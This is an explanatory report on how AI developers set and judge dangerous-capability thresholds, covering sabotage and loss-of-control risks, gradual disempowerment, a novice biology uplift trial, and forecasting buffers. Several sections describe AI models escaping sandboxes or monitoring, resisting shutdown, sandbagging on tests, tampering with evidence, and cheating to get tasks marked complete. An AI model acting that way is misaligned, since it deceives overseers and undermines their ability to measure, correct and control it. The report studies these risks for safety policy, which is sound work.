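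Reliance and access belong in the definition because the harm a model can do depends on them as well as on its skills. A model that writes a company's code and runs its safety tests could do lasting damage with skills that would be harmless in a chat window. A system could cross this threshold without killing anyone, and the sabotage might go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic defines the threshold by an irreversible change in the odds of a later catastrophe, which comes closer to describing the start of an existential risk than any death toll does.

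Anthropic's definition depends on what the system could do if something directed it towards sabotage, whether or not there is any sign of that. The company uses evidence about propensity only afterwards, when it argues that the system is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its case therefore depends heavily on the models' propensities, which are hard to observe because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this as a limitation.

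The three ingredients also affect one another. A model that is good at hacking can create opportunities for itself. Under its High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI says that if a model could act alone for long periods and get past sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) or monitoring, the company could lose its ability to track every other risk. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The previous version focused on when a model starts to think deceptively.

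According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, people could lose control of a system that has no propensity for sabotage.

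### Automated research as a gateway

Developers set thresholds for automated AI research because it could bring all the other dangerous abilities sooner, even though it doesn't kill anyone directly. Anthropic writes that faster AI research alone could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. OpenAI worries that new risks, including risks to human control of the AI system itself, would appear faster than its staff could find and reduce them.

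OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement shows how this could happen. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024, and the faster pace must last for several months. If a thorough safety study took 12 weeks, researchers could finish studying one generation before the next arrived at the 2024 pace, but three more generations would appear during the study at the faster pace.

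Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also wrote that the acceleration of AI progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included speed limits among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

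Faster research need not mean that a catastrophe is close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. If both judgements are correct, a developer can pass this gateway, or at least its first warning point, while the immediate danger is still small. How much danger follows depends on what the faster research produces and how well people control it.

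### Slow routes with no single crossing

The routes described so far all involve an especially capable system. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this familiar kind of risk "decisive" because an advanced system causes a sudden and overwhelming disaster. She contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock.

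Her main scenario combines manipulation, insecure digital systems, mass surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and the erosion of rights. None of these would end civilisation alone. But the parts of a society depend on each other, so damage to one can weaken the rest. For instance, people who no longer trust their sources of information will find it harder to agree on how to handle an economic crisis. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

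*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to existential catastrophe that needs neither a collapse nor an AI system that seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems become better or cheaper at these roles, organisations have good reasons to replace people, and those that refuse may lose to competitors. Institutions that need people less also have less reason to look after them. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and are often less responsive to their citizens.

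Losses in one part of society then make losses elsewhere harder to resist. Companies that no longer depend on human workers can use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes it harder for people to use either to protect their position. If this continues, humanity could permanently lose control of its future. That would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, even if every AI system had done what its owner asked.

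Testing a model can't reveal either process, because the danger lies in how many organisations use AI systems and what they use them for. A large number of ordinary models might do as much damage as one very powerful model. SB 53 excludes such harms because it counts only harm from a single incident. OpenAI has five criteria for giving a capability its own thresholds, and slow routes don't meet them well. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what was possible without frontier AI. Its harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In gradual disempowerment, the early harm is neither, and it becomes impossible to remedy only at the end, when a threshold would be useless.

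Anthropic comes a little closer to the concern that Kulveit and colleagues raise. One of its reasons for the automated R&D threshold is that fast progress in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. But that would be a sudden change, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a slow one.

Both accounts argue from mechanisms, so they make a stronger case that these routes are possible than that they are likely. A critic could reply that people would notice their influence shrinking and use the votes and money they still had to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires that correction to fail in the economy, politics and culture together. They argue that it would because power in one area can be used to gain power in another, which is plausible but hard to measure in advance.

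### MIRI researchers' objection to the frameworks

Slow routes are one danger that the policies leave out. Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger of superhuman AI, think such omissions undermine the whole approach. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' policies dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They do not claim to speak for MIRI.

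They begin with the size of the possible loss. A bridge collapse can't kill a billion people, so engineers know roughly how bad one could be. AI developers themselves discuss human extinction as a possible outcome of their work. Society can tolerate mistakes while it learns to make safer cars, but mistakes on the scale possible with AI are unacceptable.

Their next premise is that a policy based on listed dangers protects only against those dangers, and the list is bound to be incomplete. They compare this to crossing a minefield, where people have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid the ones they can't yet detect. They find that the companies mostly just avoid the dangers they can already detect. They also doubt that each harm has a minimal set of required capabilities, as Google DeepMind's method assumed. A model's practical knowledge of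 biology might enable someone to make an engineered pathogen, but so might its ability to learn any skill, or its skill at planning and delegating. Because abilities tend to improve together, a model that crosses one threshold may also have crossed others that nobody thought to set.

Collman and colleagues argue that, even for the dangers on the list, tests can miss an ability and safeguards can fail. They add that if a system is very good at finding weak points, safeguards that cover 99% of the ways in could stop it only 1% of the time.

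Finally, none of the five policies required the company to estimate the total risk, including risks from unknown sources, or to say how much risk it would accept. From these premises, the researchers conclude that a developer who continues anyway is acting as if the unlisted, undetected and unmitigated dangers were small. This confidence is unreasonable because the developer has not shown that the dangers are small.

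The premise that the lists are incomplete has held up well. Collman and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, yet had left highly persuasive AI off its list because it did not understand the risk well enough. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, but Anthropic's current policy still has no such threshold.

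The premise about a 99% defence is reasonable if an AI system or a determined attacker is searching for the 1% it misses. But if failures happen by accident, a defence that covers 99% of them prevents most of the harm. The premise therefore assumes a capable adversary, and if that adversary is an AI system, it also assumes something about the system's propensities.

The demand for numbers is harder to judge. The top of Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic was 85 times the bottom, and the range for unknown dangers would presumably be even wider. Collman and colleagues reply that giving a wide range is honest when people know little, and that developers should publish their guesses or at least show them to auditors with the power to stop them. The public would learn more than if developers said nothing, but this would not settle whether to continue, because the two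 ends of such a range could justify opposite decisions.

Developers have met some of these demands since the review. Anthropic's Risk Reports must now assess overall risk, and Anthropic explicitly claims in the August report that its "threat modeling is sufficient". The MIRI researchers had also objected that Google DeepMind treated automated research mainly as something outsiders might misuse, when the greater danger was that a developer would create an uncontrollable system in-house. Google DeepMind now also calls for a safety case before large-scale internal use. These changes make the developers' reasoning easier to check, but they don't solve the problem of dangers that nobody has thought of.

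OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits that depend less on a list of foreseen dangers. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and want companies to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass one. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A general measure like this might detect an increase in ability even if nobody had foreseen the resulting danger. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

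### Lesser disasters as an early warning

A defender of the current thresholds can accept that they are set far below extinction and see this as an advantage. On some routes to extinction, the ability to cause a smaller disaster should come first. RAND's conditions for devastation are easier to meet than its conditions for extinction, and a model that can help someone cause a pandemic will probably exist before one that can help kill every survivor. A threshold at the lower level leaves time to prepare. It also applies to something developers can study now, which matters because nobody can learn from an extinction after it has happened.

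OpenAI designed its self-improvement thresholds this way. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. By then, the company wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical, because these large investments take time. Similarly, when sabotage first becomes plausible, Anthropic allows the argument for a system's safety to be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the system can't do. It expects to need more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

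This defence works best for misuse. With loss of control, a smaller disaster may not come first, because successful sabotage could stay hidden until the catastrophe it made possible. Gradual disempowerment may never produce an event that anyone would recognise as a disaster.

The length of the warning also depends on the pace of research. Suppose two years of progress at the 2024 rate separate a lower threshold from an existential danger. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, the same progress would take less than five months. Automated research could therefore eliminate most of the warning time the lower thresholds were supposed to provide.

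### Necessary and sufficient capabilities

An ability is necessary for a route to catastrophe if the route can't happen without it. It is sufficient if it would lead to catastrophe whatever else was true. The table applies both tests to the main abilities.

| Ability | Necessary for an existential catastrophe? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known weapons | No, though it makes mass killing easier | No |
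| Helping experts design new pathogens | Yes, for an engineered pandemic that depends on AI | No: someone must want to use it, reach isolated survivors or cause permanent collapse, and defeat the response |
| Breaking into well-defended computer systems | Only where the attacker has to seize physical systems or escape controls | No |
| Acting covertly and autonomously | Yes, for deliberate sabotage by a misaligned system | No: it also needs the propensity and the opportunity |
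| Automating AI research | No: people could build dangerous systems themselves, more slowly | No |
| Doing most human work at lower cost | Yes, for gradual disempowerment | No: people must also adopt such systems widely and fail to protect their influence |

None of the abilities in the table is enough by itself to cause an existential catastrophe. Automated research comes closest because it could supply the others, but causing a catastrophe would still take misuse, misalignment or a failure of human oversight. Altman and Brockman's argument suggests one possible exception, a system so far beyond human understanding that people would lose control of it whatever its aims. No developer has set a threshold at that level, and losing control of a system with good aims might not be a catastrophe.

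None of the three policies has a threshold for the last ability in the table. Part of Anthropic's automated R&D threshold resembles it but covers only the company's own researchers and engineers, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with every workforce.

If a model clearly lacks an ability that a route requires, its developer can rule out that route for that model. Finding the ability proves much less, because the other conditions may be missing. But even ruling out a route is difficult when one ability can substitute for another, as in the MIRI researchers' example. A model that lacks practical knowledge of biology might still be able to help make a new pathogen by learning what it needs or directing people who already know it.

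## How is a model judged to have crossed a threshold?

A developer can't directly test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon without having someone try. It has to build an argument from indirect evidence, and people in the company then decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out a procedure for this, which was in force when the company first found that it could no longer conclude that a model was below one of its weapons thresholds. In the current version, Anthropic asks for a strong argument but leaves the method open, because it says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

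### From threat model to signature

Under the 2025 procedure, a new model got a full assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have one, or if the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered one. Anthropic took "notably more capable" to mean either a gain on automated tests in the dangerous fields equivalent to four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements in the techniques people use to get more out of a model. It used elapsed time for the second criterion because it had no way to measure those improvements. A model that had gained one narrow skill the automated tests didn't cover might not get a full assessment.

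The full assessment began with a threat model, a description of who might attack, by what route, and what currently holds them back. Staff also had to argue that they had not overlooked any serious threat. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic withholds the weapons pathways it prioritised, to avoid encouraging attempts. That is sensible, but it prevents most specialists who might notice an omission from checking for one. The company does list some of its uncertainties, including how many potential attackers there are and how long they would need access to a model before it helped them.

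Next, the assessors look for the obstacle that most limits attackers. Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. Help matters most at those steps. Suppose an attacker must complete two steps, with an 80% chance of success at one and 5% at the other, so 4% of attempts succeed. A model that makes the easier step certain raises this only to 5%, while one that doubles the chance at the harder step raises it to 8%.

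Experts can misjudge which step will be hardest for novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, expected novices to struggle with growing human cells, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA and producing a virus.

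The assessors then need proxy tasks, which resemble the dangerous work closely enough to be informative but are safe to run. For example, they might ask a model to find the mistake in a virology protocol. A good score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a user could get it from the model and apply it. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write many of these questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. A poor score can also mislead if the test is faulty, so Anthropic required its staff to check for faults during testing.

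A poor score is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the testers didn't try hard to bring out the most it can do, an effort called elicitation. Under Anthropic's 2025 procedure, staff had to test versions without the usual safety training, on the assumption that attackers might steal a model or defeat its refusals. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as further training, expert prompting, or software that lets the model use tools.

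In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, but the choice of technique can change a score a great deal. If a model solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts, it will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. The higher figure is more relevant to an expert attacker, who could pick out the correct answer, than to a novice, who might not be able to.

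In 2025, staff weighed this evidence in a Capability Report and argued that the model was "sufficiently" far below the threshold, though the policy did not define "sufficiently" with a number. They drew on outside testers and partner organisations where they could, and informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. Two competent readers could accept every test result in such a report and still disagree about whether the model was far enough below the threshold.

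The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, as they still do for Risk Reports. Both work for Anthropic, which bears the burden if a model is found to have crossed a threshold. As a check, Anthropic now shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether it followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right. GovAI judges that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

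Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, while a written test can make it look more dangerous than it would be if a novice used it. An outsider therefore can't correct for these errors by assuming that developers always overestimate or always underestimate the danger.

### Ruling out, ruling in and the grey zone

While models are weak, it is much easier to show that a model lacks a capability (ruling it out) than to show that it has one (ruling it in). If a model can't answer textbook questions about viruses, it can't coach anyone through making one, so a simple test is enough to rule that capability out. Ruling it in is harder because even if a model answers every question correctly, that doesn't show whether real people would get further with its help.

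A developer may be unable to show either that a model has crossed a threshold or that it is safely below it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had passed it. In a footnote, the company predicted that there might be a substantial period when it could not show that models were close to a threshold but also could not rule it out.

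Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls this the "grey zone". He helped develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's own policy. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross while serious risk could still be prevented, but only once the evidence was strong enough to win support for worldwide action. He expects a long period in which developers can't make a good case that risks are low and nobody can yet make a broadly convincing case that they are high. He thinks a company that stopped alone during that period would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

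Anthropic's announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a similar "zone of ambiguity". The company's own staff were unsure whether models had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for the wider action it had hoped a crossing would prompt.

How much the grey zone matters depends partly on who carries the burden of proof. A company must show regulators that a new drug is safe before selling it. Under a similar rule for AI, a model in the grey zone would fail. Karnofsky acknowledges that he may have overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. Better tests would therefore remove only some of the difficulty he describes, because part of it is political.

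The grey zone extends beyond biology. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached what was then its lower threshold for automated research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore didn't rely on that judgement alone, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

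### The ASL-3 activation of May 2025

Anthropic first used its stricter safeguards in 2025. Earlier that year, it had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet without them because it judged the model to be far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved somewhat on the proxy tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic warned that the model's successors might soon approach or cross the threshold.

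After that launch, Anthropic decided to put the ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice running them.

That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, including those about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model behaved in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved less and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections on Opus 4 and activated them when it released the model in May 2025.

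Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards. It was still evaluating the model, and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. It did claim to have ruled out that the model had reached the next threshold, ASL-4.

The safeguards were real but fairly narrow. At first, the classifiers that screened users' conversations covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also described more than 100 controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would have to copy them slowly or use a conspicuous amount of bandwidth.

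In February 2026, more than nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort, including a well-resourced randomised trial. He did not claim that anyone had shown it to be low. Nobody can therefore say when a Claude model crossed this threshold, or be sure that Opus 4 ever did. We know only when Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model was below it.

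### What a randomised trial found

Anthropic says it supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence. In that trial, Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices do lab work as much as the models' test scores suggest.

The researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours, the participants worked through five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used safe materials, and the virus they tried to make was a kind common in gene therapy. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which supplies to choose. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without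 the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed them, compared with five of the 76 without. The table compares these results with what people expected beforehand.

| Completed the three central tasks | Internet only | With language models |
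|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Because both groups had so few successes, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit, and the bottom row therefore does not prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect.

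The researchers also looked at partial progress, where the models seem to have helped a little. Participants with language models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

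Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1, which would mean that access helps.

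A developer could conclude from this that the language models of mid-2025 probably didn't triple a novice's success on such a task. It could not conclude whether they helped at all, because the interval runs from a modest loss to well past a doubling, though most of it lies above 1. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly" help, with no figure given, so even if the ratio were known to be exactly 1.42, people could still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

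Righetti, who is also one of the trial's senior authors, uses a hypothetical threshold of a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science graduates who can produce an influenza virus. For the trial's three central tasks together, the statistical model gives a multiplier of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% who succeeded with the internet alone, the top of that interval adds about 9 percentage points. A simple comparison of the two groups, without the model, gives an upper limit of 2.62, which adds about 11 points. The choice of analysis therefore decides whether the trial appears to exclude an effect of the size Righetti worried about. The comparison with his threshold is rough because the trial used a different virus and a shorter period, and five successes are an unreliable baseline.

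The study may overstate what people could do with a model's help in some ways and understate it in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have stopped some of them. But they weren't allowed to study the subject outside their sessions, and they may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two fifths of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so practice alone may not improve results. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

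The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the models available at its start included the Claude Opus 4 series, so it bears quite directly on the model that had led Anthropic to activate ASL-3. But the paper appeared in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already out. Anthropic calls the results ambiguous and adds that such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

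### Tests that are too easy, and scores that depend on counting

Quick tests give an answer within days, but Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the ones that measure biological knowledge. Once a model passes a test, that test can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. If every new model passes, the test also can't show which of them is more dangerous.

The same has happened with software tests. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out both of its automated research thresholds by showing that a model couldn't independently do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This was a sensible shortcut, because a model that can't manage a day's programming can't replace a researcher, but it works only while models fail the tasks.

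METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. For each estimate, METR used a different way of counting the runs in which the model cheated by getting a task marked as complete without doing it as intended. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest.

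For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three without cheating, fails four and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If testers discard the runs in which it cheated, the rate is three out of seven, or 43%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60%, which puts the model above the 50% line for tasks of that length. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. When the success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the rate causes a much larger change in the time horizon.

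None of these rules is clearly correct. Cheating doesn't show whether a model could have done the task, and finding a flaw in a scoring system is itself a skill that matters for safety. If a model cheats mainly on the tasks it finds hardest, discarding those runs makes it look more capable than it is. A cautious developer would use the highest estimate when arguing that a model lacks a capability, and the lowest when arguing that it has one. All three of METR's figures exceed eight hours, the upper end of Anthropic's old shortcut, so a test of that length would no longer be enough to show that a model like this one is below the threshold, whichever counting rule is used.

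### Models that recognise a test

Every step so far depends on the model doing its best. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Awareness alone needn't distort a measurement of ability, just as a student who knows it is exam day may simply work harder. But if the model deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags", its score will understate its ability.

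A hypothetical example shows how the possibility that a model holds back weakens the case for ruling out a dangerous ability. Suppose testers initially put the chance that a model has the ability at 30%. Their test detects the ability 95% of the time if the model tries, and a model without the ability always fails. If models always try, a failure lowers the chance that this model has the ability to about 2%. If one in five models with the ability would hold back and fail, the same result lowers the chance only to about 9%. A developer that had decided to accept no more than 5% could then not rule out the ability.

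Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, weakens evidence that a capability is absent, because a model can fail a test of a skill it has. It doesn't weaken evidence that a capability is present, since a model can't pass a test by holding back. Cheating has the opposite effect, because it can let a model pass without having the skill. As models get better at both, it becomes harder to tell from either a pass or a failure whether a model has crossed a threshold.

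Anthropic's 2025 procedure required testers to give models at least some extra training to reduce refusals. This helps when a model openly declines a dangerous task, but is less certain to help when a model appears to try and gets the answer wrong. Evidence from ordinary work may be harder to distort, because a model would have to hide its ability from the people who use it every day as well as from its testers.

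Tests of propensity are more vulnerable, since a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, so it doesn't guarantee that it can always make a strong case that its models won't commit sabotage. At the automated research threshold, where AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, the policy calls for careful study of whether models have tampered with the evidence. It also requires outside reviewers to understand how evaluations can mislead.

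### What a precautionary declaration asserts

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity "as a precaution" and applied the matching safeguards. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, it did so without claiming to have established that the model had crossed the threshold.

A declaration of this kind means that the developer could not satisfy itself that the model was below the threshold, and has switched on the safeguards for models above it. It doesn't mean that the model has the capability or that a catastrophe has become likely. The developer may even think a crossing is unlikely, but switch on the safeguards because wrongly leaving them off would do more harm than wrongly putting them on. If it would do 50 times as much harm, the developer should put them on whenever the chance of a crossing is greater than 1 in 51, or about 2%. A headline that reads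 "AI model crosses bioweapons threshold" could therefore be about a model that its developer thinks is probably below the threshold.

Developers can also use the same wording when they have very different evidence. One may have run every test it could think of and found the results evenly balanced, while another may have skipped the expensive tests because it meant to apply the safeguards anyway. Skipping those tests isn't necessarily worse for safety, and it may free staff to work on the safeguards, but outsiders learn less about the model. To tell the two cases apart, outsiders need the test results and the reasoning as well as the label. They also need these for firmer ratings, such as the Critical level in cybersecurity that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

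Developers can more easily take precautions when the safeguards are not burdensome. Anthropic says it was able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but warns that this may not hold at higher levels. If the response were to stop training for a year, wrongly declaring a crossing would be a much more serious mistake. In the example above, a developer that considered a false declaration as bad as a missed crossing would wait until a crossing was more likely than not. An equally careful company could therefore see the same test results and declare nothing.

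## Can a crossing be foreseen?

Some safeguards take months to build, so a developer that learns of a crossing only when it happens may have to run the model without them or stop work until they are ready. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends setting thresholds in advance partly because defences against biological and cyber attacks may need a lot of money and lead time. To get that lead time, a developer has to know roughly how far its models are from a threshold and how fast they are approaching it.

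### The sixfold buffer

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic meant its tests to give warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. This margin, called a safety buffer, was meant to keep a model from passing a threshold between two tests. Anthropic couldn't test continuously, because serious tests took a long time and often required extra training first. It would repeat the tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

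The buffer had to be larger than the gap between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the buffer is sixfold, so the alarm point is 100. Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test, at 396 units, sets off the alarm, and effective compute still has to grow by about half before the model is dangerous. If the buffer were threefold, with the same alarm point, the model would become dangerous at 300 units and pass that point unnoticed between the two tests.

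The fourfold interval was easy to follow because a developer can track effective compute. The sixfold margin was much harder to verify, because testers have to know how a dangerous skill grows with effective compute, up to a level that no model has reached.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later. In version 2.0 of its policy, issued that month, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and asked staff for informal estimates. In the changelog, it says it still aspires to a precise buffer. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter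 one had led staff to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness.

### How long a buffer lasts

Even a correct buffer is measured in effective compute, but engineers need calendar time. Suppose that the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. A sixfold buffer lasts T years, where 15^T = 6, so T = ln 6 / ln 15 = 0.66 years, or about eight months. If algorithms instead become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year and the buffer lasts ln 6 / ln 30 = 0.53 years, or a little over six months.

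The table adds two growth rates from Anthropic's illustration of its automated R&D threshold, ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year when progress is twice as fast. The last column shows the time left if the alarm comes as late as the fourfold interval allows, when only a 1.5-fold margin remains.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Full sixfold buffer | Time left after the latest possible alarm |
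|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 15-fold | 7.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 30-fold | 6.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

For a given buffer, doubling the rate of progress halves the notice a developer gets before the danger point. The developer could enlarge the buffer, but the notice grows much more slowly than the buffer does. At 15-fold growth a year, 16 months' notice would require a 36-fold buffer, and an alarm set that far below the danger point would go off for many harmless models.

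All these figures assume steady growth. If a new method suddenly made training three times as efficient, a sixfold buffer would shrink to a twofold one, which lasts about three months at 15-fold annual growth. A tenfold improvement would take a model from just below the alarm point to well past the danger point with no test in between.

Yearly averages also don't show what happens within a single training run. If the computers run at a constant rate, a model's effective compute is proportional to the number of days it has trained. A model that would become dangerous on day 90 reaches the alarm point on day 15, leaving 75 days, while one that would become dangerous on day 30 reaches it on day 5, leaving 25.

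### Gains made after training

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools, writing better prompts, or letting it do more computation on each problem. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) calculated how much extra training computation would have produced the same benchmark gains. Most of the techniques they surveyed matched the gain from increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Any extra training the techniques needed usually took less than 1% of the computation used in the original run.

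If someone discovers a technique worth a fivefold increase in effective compute after a model's last test, a sixfold buffer shrinks to 1.2-fold, which is less than a month at 15-fold annual growth. Anthropic's first policy partly allowed for this by counting a model as dangerous if the best techniques known at the time could make it so for less than 1% of its training cost, but testers can't try techniques that haven't been invented yet.

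The effect of extra computation is clearest in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on hacking tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per task, so that it can compare results over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate how long a task they could manage. In larger simulations, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that performance would probably have kept improving beyond that. A model may therefore be past a threshold only for attackers who can pay for enough computation. As computation gets cheaper, more attackers can do so, even if the model stays the same.

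A developer may also keep training a model under the same name. AISI received a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

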